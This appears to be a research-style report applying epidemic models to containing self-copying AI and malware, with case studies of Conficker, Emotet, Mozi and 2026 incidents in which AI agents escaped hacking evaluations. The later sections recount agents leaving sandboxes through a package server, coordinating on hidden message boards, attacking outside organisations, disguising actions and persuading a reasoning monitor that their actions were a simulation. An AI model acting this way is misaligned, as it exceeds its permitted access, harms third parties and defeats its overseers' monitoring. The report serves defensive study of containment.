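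Suppose a worm can run only on scarce GPU servers, and its visible copies occupy 80% of them and lock out other copies. A hidden copy that could start 0.5 new ones a day on an empty network would start only 0.1, because four out of five attempts would reach an occupied server. With a removal rate of 0.15 a day, the hidden copies would die out. But if defenders deleted all the visible copies overnight, the servers would be free and the hidden copies would start growing at a rate of 0.35 a day.

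Even then, defenders can patch servers, an option that doctors lack. Patching a server keeps hidden copies out as well as a visible copy occupying it would, provided that the patch closes the way in that the hidden copies use. Leaving visible copies in place would make sense only if defenders could delete them but could not yet secure their servers, and only if the visible copies did less harm in the meantime than the hidden ones would.

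## What elimination requires and how slowing helps

To eliminate an AI threat, defenders have to deal with the running copies, any dormant copies and the means of starting new ones. A dormant copy is a set of weights and software left on a machine with a trigger, such as a date, that will launch it later. It does not start new copies while it waits, so a defender who looks only for activity will miss it. The means of starting new copies include stored weights, the people who released the threat, and any other malicious program that could reinstall it.

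Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, divides the response to a runaway AI into containment and neutralisation. Containment takes away what the AI needs to operate, such as computing power and network connections, but some copies may survive. Neutralisation ends the threat, and responders have to finish it before they relax containment, or the threat will return. Gruetzemacher warns that a contained AI might leave dormant clones on scattered devices. Poor record-keeping could also leave agents running. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a "shadow population" of self-copying agents that a company believes it has shut down but that continue to operate without oversight.

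To eliminate the threat from one network, defenders can leave the means of restarting it in place elsewhere, as long as they keep those means out of that network. To eradicate the threat, they would have to remove those means everywhere.

### Dowdle's conditions applied to software

Dowdle gives three main signs that people could eradicate a disease: they have an intervention that stops it from spreading, they have a practical test for infections that could spread, and the disease depends on humans and cannot multiply in any other animal or in the environment.

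For software, the intervention is usually a patch. Software makers can patch millions of machines in days, much faster than doctors can vaccinate millions of people. But some manufacturers no longer update their devices, and fixing one vulnerability may not be enough. Zhou and Freeman point out that an AI replicator, unlike ordinary malware, could work out how to use unfamiliar devices on its own.

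Finding no copies is meaningful only if detection is good enough that defenders would probably have found any that remained. If defenders have a 10% chance of finding a given running copy each day, they have a 99% chance of finding it within 44 days. If the daily chance is 1%, that takes 458 days. Days without finding a running copy are no evidence against dormant ones, so defenders also have to search stored files. The test they use must also raise few false alarms. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000 clean machines, a search of a million machines produces about 1,000 false alarms, and defenders could easily miss ten real copies among them. Finding the weights of a popular open-weight model on a disk proves little, because many people have them for ordinary reasons.

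Dowdle says a reservoir does not always prevent eradication if people have tools that can reach it, but nobody can recall downloaded model weights. Eradication might still be possible if the threat were built on a private model whose weights had leaked to only a few places and investigators could trace them all.

Dowdle notes that elimination can be possible in a region with good sanitation and health services but not in one that lacks them. Similarly, eliminating a threat from one company's network would not show that it could be eradicated everywhere.

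### Copies that a clean-up misses

A clean-up will usually miss a few copies. In the simple model, a copy either disappears before starting another, with probability d/(b + d), or starts another first, with probability b/(b + d). If it starts another, there are two lines of descent that both have to die out. If q is the chance that the line from a single copy dies out, then

q = d/(b + d) + b/(b + d) × q².

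When R is above 1, the solution is q = d/b = 1/R. When R is 1 or less, q is 1. If R is above 1 and a clean-up misses n copies, the probability that all their lines die out is (1/R)ⁿ.

| R after the clean-up | One copy missed | Three copies missed | Ten copies missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 0.8% | 1 in 10 million |
| 2.5 | 40% | 6% | 1 in 9,500 |
| 1.5 | 67% | 30% | 1 in 58 |
| 1.25 | 80% | 51% | 1 in 9 |
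| 1.1 | 91% | 75% | 39% |
| 1 or less | certain | certain | certain |

Suppose R is 5 and defenders find and delete 90 of 100 copies. The remaining ten will almost certainly spread again, returning to 100 in about six days. If the defenders instead block 75% of copying, R falls to 1.25, but the copies still reach a million after about a year. Doing both gives a one in nine chance of ending the outbreak, which is about a million times the chance from deletion alone. If the outbreak survives, it takes roughly three months to return to 100 copies, so the defenders have time to try again.

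The slowing measure has to stay in place while the lines die out. If the defenders lift it after 30 days and R returns to 5, the chance of success is about one in 40. If they lift it after 90 days, the chance is about one in 12.

Extinction can also take a long time, even when it is certain. If a tenth of copies disappear each day and R is exactly 1, it would take 27 years to be 99% sure that ten missed copies and all their descendants had died out. It would take about nine months if R were 0.8, and about four months if R were 0.5.

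These odds assume that the copies are independent, that b and d stay constant, and that a copy is as likely to disappear on its first day as on any other. If every copy instead lasted exactly ten days, fewer lines would end early, and the one-in-nine chance would fall to about one in 100. The copies would not be independent if a patch closed the only way in, which would halt the spread of every line together and make elimination more likely. They would also not be independent if they shared new ways in, which would make elimination less likely.

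The copies that a clean-up misses may also be unusually hard to find. If defenders remove only 5% of them a day instead of 10%, their R is 2.5 rather than 1.25, and the chance that all ten lines die out is one in 9,500. The same search would probably miss them again, so the second search should use a different method.

### Copies that spread before anyone can find them

Even a defence that removes every copy it detects will fail if the copies spread too much before detection. Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004) analysed the same problem in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, for diseases that doctors control by isolating people with symptoms. They use θ for the share of transmission from people who have no symptoms yet or never develop any. If doctors isolate everyone perfectly as soon as symptoms appear, each case still infects R × θ others. Isolation alone therefore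 reverses the outbreak only if θ is below 1/R.

For SARS, the respiratory disease that spread in 2003, Fraser and colleagues estimated θ at less than 11% and R in Hong Kong at 2 to 4. With perfect isolation, each patient would infect fewer than 0.44 others, so isolation could stop the disease. For HIV, θ was above 80%, and isolation would fail at any R above 1.25. For pandemic influenza, θ was 30% to 50%, and the model predicted that the disease would be very hard to control even with 90% effective quarantine and contact tracing.

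For AI copies, θ is the share of copying that happens before defenders can detect the copy responsible. In the example with an R of 5, defenders have to find each copy within about two days of its start to reverse the growth. Blocking 75% of copying extends that limit to 16 days. If defenders found every copy after exactly ten days, the median time Mandiant reports for companies to detect an intruder, they would be too late at the original copying rate but in time at the slower one.

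If defenders catch only a share ε of the copies that become detectable, the condition for reversing the growth is

R × (1 − ε + ε × θ) < 1.

The table shows the share they have to catch.

| R before detection and removal | 10% of copying happens before detection | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 89% | impossible | impossible |
| 2.5 | 67% | 86% | impossible |
| 1.25 | 22% | 29% | 40% |

Slowing the spread can thus make an impossible task easy. Tracing contacts also helps. For smallpox, Fraser and colleagues found that isolating 90% of patients might not be enough, but that combining isolation with effective tracing would control an outbreak. The equivalent for AI copies would be to use network records to check every machine a detected copy had contacted, including those that showed no sign of infection.

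Fraser and colleagues expected that contact tracing for the first few hundred cases of a new disease would be enough to estimate R and θ. Investigators of an AI outbreak could estimate both the same way if they recorded when each copy started, when it made others and when they could first have detected it. The disease model assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, so the estimates would be less reliable on an uneven network.

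### Conficker was contained but not eliminated

The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008 and spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had just patched. Two months later, a third of machines still lacked the patch. In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) used nearly six years of records to study how the worm grew and declined.

Machines infected with the worm looked for instructions at 250 new internet addresses every day, and the attackers could reach them by registering just one. In early 2009 a group of companies and researchers began registering or blocking all the addresses first. They made two small mistakes in March, which let the attackers update some of the machines to a version that tried 50,000 addresses a day. In April the attackers used that version to sell fake anti-virus software to close to a million people. But the defenders mostly succeeded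 in cutting off the attackers, who eventually abandoned the worm.

Conficker needed no instructions to copy itself, so it kept spreading. Infections peaked around the end of 2010, then fell by 37% a year in the median country. After six years, nearly a million machines were still infected. At a decline of 37% a year, it would take about 30 years to get from a million infected machines to one.

Several countries had set up national centres to help internet providers and their customers clean infected machines. Asghari and colleagues found that these centres had no visible effect on how fast Conficker grew, how high it peaked or how quickly it declined. The centres in Germany and the Netherlands said they had passed data on Conficker to providers, but the providers may have given a neutralised worm low priority. Two North American providers that warned customers said some ignored repeated notices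 and others were soon reinfected.

Conficker shows that defenders can prevent most of the harm from a self-copying program without eliminating it. The remaining infections still mattered, because machines open to Conficker were often open to other malware. About 15% of the internet addresses linked to GameoverZeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet, also appeared in the Conficker records. The overlap was 6% when Asghari and colleagues compared the two sets of addresses day by day, which reduces errors from machines changing addresses.

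### Emotet came back after police removed it

Emotet spread through email attachments, and its operators sold other criminals access to infected machines. It infected more than 1.6 million computers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*. In January 2021, authorities from eight countries took control of its network of several hundred servers. Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) says the authorities redirected the infected machines to police servers. On 25 April the police used this control to uninstall Emotet from large numbers of infected computers.

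According to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021), the uninstallation effectively wiped out the whole botnet. But on the evening of 14 November, according to cyber.wtf's *tl;dr* (2021), security researchers saw another botnet, TrickBot, trying to download a new version of Emotet onto machines it had already infected. The new version had been compiled about 35 minutes earlier. It resembled the old one but encrypted its communications differently.

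The police came close to eliminating Emotet's running copies, but it was able to return without any of them because somebody could still produce the program and TrickBot could supply machines to run it on. At the time of the takedown, the journalist Sean Lyngaas quoted John Fokker, a former Dutch cybercrime investigator, as saying that success often depends less on seizing servers than on arresting the main people and keeping them in custody. The new botnet was small at first, so the operation still set the criminals back by months.

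### An AI copy that needs no controller

Emotet depended on servers, which police could seize and then use to uninstall it. Conficker could spread by itself but needed instructions to do most of its harm. An AI copy that carries its own model and chooses its own actions would need neither those servers nor instructions. So cutting it off from the people who released it would not make it harmless, and defenders might have no way to tell every copy to uninstall itself.

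The nearest precedent is Mozi, a botnet of routers, video recorders and other connected devices that appeared in 2019. Infected devices pass the malware and instructions directly to one another. In late 2023, somebody sent out an update that shut down the original malware and took its place. Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, in *MoZombie*, monitored Mozi in 2025 and still found an average of 12,501 infected devices a day. Earlier studies had found daily averages of about 10,000 to 20,000.

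Half of the observed Mozi infections lasted less than about ten and a half hours. Mozi therefore persists by constantly infecting devices, some of them probably for a second or third time. Closing the ways in would reduce the number of new infections, and the existing ones would soon disappear.

Mohammed and colleagues also identified 83 devices that stayed active throughout their monitoring of the network. These devices were only 0.02% of the total, but 71% of the others had them in their contact lists at some point. Removing them could damage the network but would not necessarily stop the spread, because ordinary infected devices also carry the program and search for new devices to infect.

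Mozi survives although nobody appears to be improving it. The newest weakness it exploits dates from 2022, and no new versions appeared during the study. An AI copy might find new weaknesses as defenders fixed the old ones, though it would have fewer devices to use because it needs more memory and computing power.

### If elimination is impossible or too expensive

Trying to eliminate a threat can be a mistake even when everyone wants it gone. Campaigns against malaria, yellow fever and yaws failed to eradicate those diseases, though Dowdle says they taught public health officials a great deal. He warns that eradication campaigns cost more in the short term, may fail and can divert resources from more important health problems. Gruetzemacher treats some losses of control over AI as impossible to reverse. Others might be reversible only through measures that do great harm themselves, such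 as shutting down the power that food production and life-support equipment depend on.

The value of attempting elimination depends on the chance of success. Suppose it costs $10 million a year to hold R below 1, and $2.5 million a year to guard against new arrivals once the copies are gone. Elimination would save $7.5 million a year. At a discount rate of 5%, saving that much indefinitely is worth $150 million today. An attempt with a one in nine chance of success is therefore worth up to about $17 million, while one with a chance of one in ten million is worth about $15. These figures leave out the harm the copies would do while they remained, and including it would make elimination more valuable.

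If elimination is out of reach, defenders have to keep R below 1 as long as the means of restarting the threat exist. They need to keep searching even when they find few cases, and to secure new devices as people connect them. In September 2025 Mozi infections rose sharply in Pakistan, mainly in one provider's network, where the number of infected sources went from 4 to 1,014. Mohammed and colleagues suspect that the addition of old, vulnerable devices caused the rise, since the malware did not seem to be developing.

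Such a programme also needs funding that continues after the threat drops out of the news. Asghari and colleagues recommend long-term support for the servers that identify infected machines, and they cite Finland as evidence that persistence works. Finland has had a system for notifying infected users and cleaning their machines since 2005, and its infection rates have stayed low.

A permanent slowing measure provides some protection if the other defences lapse. Suppose defenders have reduced an outbreak to 40 copies and then stop work for 30 days. If R returns to 5, there are about 6.5 million copies by the end. If a slowing measure keeps R at 1.25 during the lapse, there are only about 85. If the copies decline by 5% a day once the defenders resume work, getting back to 40 takes 15 days with the slowing measure and eight months without it.

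## Emergency measures sorted by what they change

In an emergency, defenders can change five things about a spreading AI threat: how many new copies each copy starts, how fast copies disappear, how many machines they could still take over, how many copies are running now, and how fast a source adds more. A routine measure such as replacing stolen passwords may permanently lower the growth rate, which a drastic one such as mass deletion can leave unchanged.

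Nobody has tried most of these measures against self-copying AI on real networks, so the table's entries about R are based on the arithmetic of growth and on experience with ordinary malware.

| What it changes | Measure | Can it bring R below 1? | How long it can last | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread per copy | Patching a flaw | Yes, if copies have no other way in | Permanently | Running copies and unpatched machines |
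| Spread per copy | Isolating a network | Yes, if it closes every path | Days for a working business, indefinitely for a test system | Copies inside the network |
| Spread per copy | Revoking stolen passwords and keys | Seldom by itself | Permanently, until more leak | Access that copies gained by other means |
| Removal rate | Detection and clean-up | Yes, if it finds copies before they replace themselves | As long as there are staff and money | Hidden and dormant copies |
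| Removal rate | Checks by computing providers | Yes, among their own customers | Indefinitely | Copies on home devices and with providers that do not check |
| Number of targets | Securing or disconnecting devices | Yes, if it covers enough of them | Permanently if secured, days or weeks if disconnected | Copies on the other devices |
| Current stock | Mass deletion or disconnection | No, unless defenders repeat it often or the copies need numbers to grow | A single stroke | Survivors that grow at the old rate |
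| Source | Halting a model at its developer | Yes on the developer's machines, no elsewhere | Weeks or months | Escaped copies and stolen keys |
| Source | Withdrawing public weights | No | Permanently | Every file that people have already saved |

The effect of reducing the number of targets depends on how copies search for them. Suppose ten million devices are vulnerable and R is 5. If copies try devices at random, securing 60% of the vulnerable ones lowers R to 2, and the steady number infected falls from 8 million to 2 million. If copies can immediately tell which devices are vulnerable, but not which already hold a copy, securing the same 60% hardly slows the early growth and lowers the steady number only to 3.2 million.

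### Patching when there is another way in

A conventional worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so a patch for the flaw they exploit protects every machine that installs it. The WannaCry and NotPetya worms of 2017 both used attack tools leaked from the US National Security Agency. Halstead and Righetti (2026) argue in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* that such tools are the hardest part of a destructive worm to make.

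A single patch slows the spread much less when the attacker has several ways in. Suppose a copy can exploit five flaws, and each machine has a 20% chance of having each flaw, independently of the others. The copy can then enter 67% of machines. Patching one flaw everywhere lowers that to 59%, which would reduce an R of 5 to 4.4. Patching four of the five still leaves R at about 1.5, so in this example growth reverses only when the fifth flaw is also patched.

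AI copies may also find new flaws, and defenders then have to patch them faster than the copies find them. If the copies find a new flaw every two days on average and each patch takes two weeks, about seven flaws are open at any time. If each patch takes 12 hours, there are no open flaws 78% of the time.

### How OpenAI stopped its agents

In July 2026 OpenAI had to patch flaws while agents kept finding new ones. The agents that hacked Hugging Face were taking an internal test of hacking skill in an environment without direct internet access. They could reach a package server that supplied them with software, and they used it both to leave messages for each other and to get out of the environment. OpenAI launched the agents in batches; they did not copy themselves. Those that found the messages drew others into the attack.

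The table follows OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

| Date | What changed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Monitoring raised an alert, but the staff on call let the test continue | Agents used administrator access to the package server until early July |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI rebuilt the server, which erased the agents' messages, revoked credentials and blocked the known flaw | Agents reached the internet again on 8 July and set up new message boards that day |
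| 12 July | A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, for unknown reasons | The attack on Hugging Face lost momentum |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents | On 19 July, agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI stopped the test, cut outbound connections and blocked access to the package server | The investigation linked the agents to the Hugging Face attack |
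| 23–29 July | OpenAI shut down the family of research models mainly responsible and locked away the weights | Staff found and shut down one last version on 29 July |

The first measures reduced the spread per agent and erased the stored messages, but they left the source running. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents got back on the internet just after midnight through another flaw in the same server. Erasing the old messages also helped only briefly. Three hours after the first message on the main new board, 53 agents had posted there.

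The stop on 12 July ended all eleven agents that METR's analysis ranked as the attack's most important coordinators. METR thinks an outside process probably killed them, because so many ended at once. It is hard to judge how much the stop achieved, because the agents had failed to find what they were looking for at Hugging Face and some were losing interest.

Hugging Face ended the attack on its own systems by changing several things together. According to IT Brief Australia, it closed the entry paths, removed the attackers' footholds, rebuilt compromised machines and replaced credentials. Some agents noticed that their keys no longer worked, and one decided to wait in case the service was only overloaded. But Hugging Face could protect only its own systems. The agents came from OpenAI, which did not connect its own tests with the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face's *Security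 incident disclosure* (2026).

The agents also left key material and code from the earlier break-in readable on the package server. On 19 July, agents running on a different research model came across them and used them to regain administrator access. Shutting down only the original agents would not have prevented that.

Some of the easiest measures would have acted on the source of the threat. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Removing them would probably have kept most of the agents from looking for a way out. OpenAI also found in preliminary experiments that its standard product instructions and software could make agents over a hundred times less likely to attack the systems around them.

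OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company says its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. It made that judgement in hindsight, and when an alert did reach people on 27 June, they investigated it and let the test continue.

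### Anthropic halted first and investigated afterwards

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests. When it found signs that a Claude model might have reached the internet, it stopped all such tests the same day. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff confirmed the next day that models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment had left it open.

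The halt removed the source completely, because each model had worked alone and had started no others. But it came late. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything. The first search of about 141,000 test runs also missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August. Anthropic then searched 481 million records without finding another as serious.

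In one of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of software. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but 15 computers had already installed and run it. Removal within an hour would work very well against a copy that takes days to reproduce, but a package that many machines install automatically can do its harm in less time.

Detection can also fail when the evidence comes from the AI itself. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the old records, those that review a model's written reasoning afterwards missed the PyPI incident because they accepted the model's insistence that everything was a simulation. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. About 7% of the records METR examined from the OpenAI incident contained actions that agents had disguised, though METR saw only small tests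 of the technique.

Anthropic lost some working time to the halt. Tests of unreleased models by outside partners stopped for "several weeks", according to WDEZ, and internal tests stopped only briefly. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also paused some training.

### Isolation has to close paths that nobody has used yet

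OpenAI's agents had no direct connection to the internet, but they could reach a server that had one. Isolation works only if it closes every path between the copies and their targets, including indirect paths and paths that are not in use when defenders check.

*Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026) calculated how badly a single look can mislead when connections change over time. For example, four machines might be split by a planned barrier, with A and B on one side and C and D on the other. At even steps, A connects only to B, and C only to D. At odd steps, A connects to C, and B to D. A defender who looks only at an even step sees nothing crossing the barrier and blocks nothing, yet a copy can get from A to D in two steps.

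In a simulated network of 16,384 machines built on the same principle, 93% of the time no connection crosses the barrier, but keeping the two halves apart permanently requires blocking 8,192 connections. If two permanent connections also cross, the defender sees two and has to block 8,194. Takashita considers this worse than seeing none, because a defender who sees none may doubt the instrument.

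A defender's success rate rises in proportion to the time spent watching. The pattern of connections repeats every 14 steps, so a defender who watches for seven steps and blocks every connection seen succeeds half the time. A defender who knows the exact schedule needs an average of 585 blocks at a time, but the defence fails completely if the defender's clock runs one step late.

The real internet changes much more slowly than this. In monthly records from September 2024 to September 2026, the number of connections between major networks that existed at some point was only 1.5 to 1.6 times the number in a single record, after allowing for growth. A defender working from a single record would still miss at least a third of the connections that existed over the two years.

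The remedy is to list everything each part of a system could reach, directly or through other parts, instead of what it has been seen to reach. Takashita planted eight forbidden paths in a trading program. A check of everything the code could reach found all eight, while the program's existing list of banned terms caught two. Such a check would not have shown OpenAI flaws nobody knew about, so a cautious defender would treat any shared service with an outside connection as a possible way out.

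Cutting the network also leaves copies that can continue without it. Takashita counted six ways one coding agent could carry on after a reset, none of which used the network. One was to start other agents with the same tools. If each agent asks to start ten others, the agents die out only when the system approves fewer than one request in ten, which is the 1 − 1/R rule again. At higher approval rates, containment depends on a fixed limit on how many agents can ever start.

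### Shutting down the internet

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper from the research organisation RAND, examines three measures that a country could in principle take alone and at short notice against a threat that has already spread around the world. They are a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown and the use of specialised AI tools against the rogue AI. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), none offers a reliable solution, and all carry great uncertainty and the risk of catastrophic collateral damage.

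An internet shutdown would reduce how fast each copy spreads. Suppose a million copies are running, each would normally start a new one every two days, and defenders remove a tenth of them a day. A perfect two-week shutdown that stopped all copying would leave about 247,000, but the number would return to a million three and a half days after the internet came back. In practice, copies could still spread between machines in the same data centre. Defenders would also lose the connections they use to find copies and distribute patches. If removals stopped too, the shutdown would delay the spread only for the two weeks it lasted, while hospitals, banks and food suppliers went without the networks they depend on.

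It would also be hard to carry out. *How to kill a rogue AI*, an article on Vermeer's research, points out that current models already run in several data centres at once and that a rogue AI would quickly copy itself across the servers it could reach. The internet has many parallel cables and radio links, so cutting some of them would mostly reroute traffic.

An electromagnetic pulse, which a nuclear explosion high above the Earth can produce, would damage electronics and power grids over a wide area. It would reduce both the number of copies of the AI and the number of machines they could spread to. If it destroyed 90% of the copies and the rest kept growing at 40% a day, it would delay the AI's growth by less than six days, although a shortage of working machines might slow the remaining copies. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosion for an attack.

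Specialised AI tools could raise the removal rate with less damage, because the network could keep running. But a tool that had to spread by itself to reach the copies would need an R above 1, so its makers would have a second self-amplifying process to control.

### What experts expect safeguards to do

Some measures have to be in place before an outbreak starts. Halstead and Righetti, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting events) between July 2025 and January 2026. Each round had 17 to 21 respondents. The survey covered worms that people write with AI's help to destroy or encrypt data, not worms that carry their own model.

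Respondents compared a world in which AI stopped improving with one in which it enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an "elite exploit" in three months of full-time work. An elite exploit spreads without anyone clicking on anything, gives extensive control of a machine and works on widely used software. The median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 was roughly three times as high in the second world. Expected damage for the year was two to five times as high, reaching tens of billions of dollars.

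Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion, and think that slightly different versions could have caused around $100 billion. An accidental kill switch in WannaCry's code halted it after seven hours, but defenders cannot count on an attacker making that mistake again.

Survey respondents also estimated the effects of two policies, relative to letting anyone download the models without safeguards. One keeps the models private and makes them refuse dangerous requests, which reduces the number of people who can start an outbreak. The other gives trusted defenders the models four months before everyone else, so that they can fix flaws and reduce the number of targets. The median respondent expected both policies to lower the risk, but individual estimates varied widely.

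Respondents noted that refusals would mainly stop less skilled attackers, because skilled ones could get around them. Several doubted that four months would be enough, and some thought the later public release would undo much of the benefit. The slow uptake of the Conficker patch gives some support to the doubts about four months, and defenders with early access would first have to find the flaws and write the patches.

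So few people responded that the figures are order-of-magnitude estimates at best. The median expert expected AI to reach the elite-exploit level in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative because models became much better at developing attacks in 2026.

### Starting small or stopping everything

The best reason to begin with partial steps that cause little disruption is that defenders have to act before they know what they are facing. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, players advised the US president during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and one of their central needs was to establish who was responsible. They learned that uncontrolled agents were behind it only in the second round, set about a week later. No government would shut down its networks on a guess, but companies can replace passwords,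 install patches and limit connections whoever the attacker is. At a growth rate of 40% a day, 100 copies become about 1,640 in that week. If such steps halve the copying rate, there are about 290. Several such steps together may also bring R below 1, even if none would alone.

What happened at OpenAI on 7 July is one argument for going straight to a measure that reverses growth. A partial fix looked like a solution, so the tests resumed. Agents then found a new way out, and some of them came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier message board and internet access were open. The threat may therefore have been learning while the defenders were still repairing the first fault.

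Delaying the stronger measure also means it has to last longer. Suppose defenders could block 90% of copying from the start, which would bring 100 copies down to one in about 92 days. If they first halve the copying rate for two weeks, there will be about 820 copies when they switch, and the stronger measure will have to last 134 days, or three extra days for each day of delay.

How soon to use the stronger measure depends largely on how much harm a false alarm would do. If pausing a test costs a company $200,000 and would prevent a $20 million incident if the alarm is real, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real alarm exceeds 1%. Anthropic's halt on 23 July and OpenAI's 30-minute rule both fit that reasoning. A worldwide internet shutdown over a false alarm could do as much harm as it was meant to prevent, and even if the alarm were real, the shutdown might gain only a couple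 of weeks.
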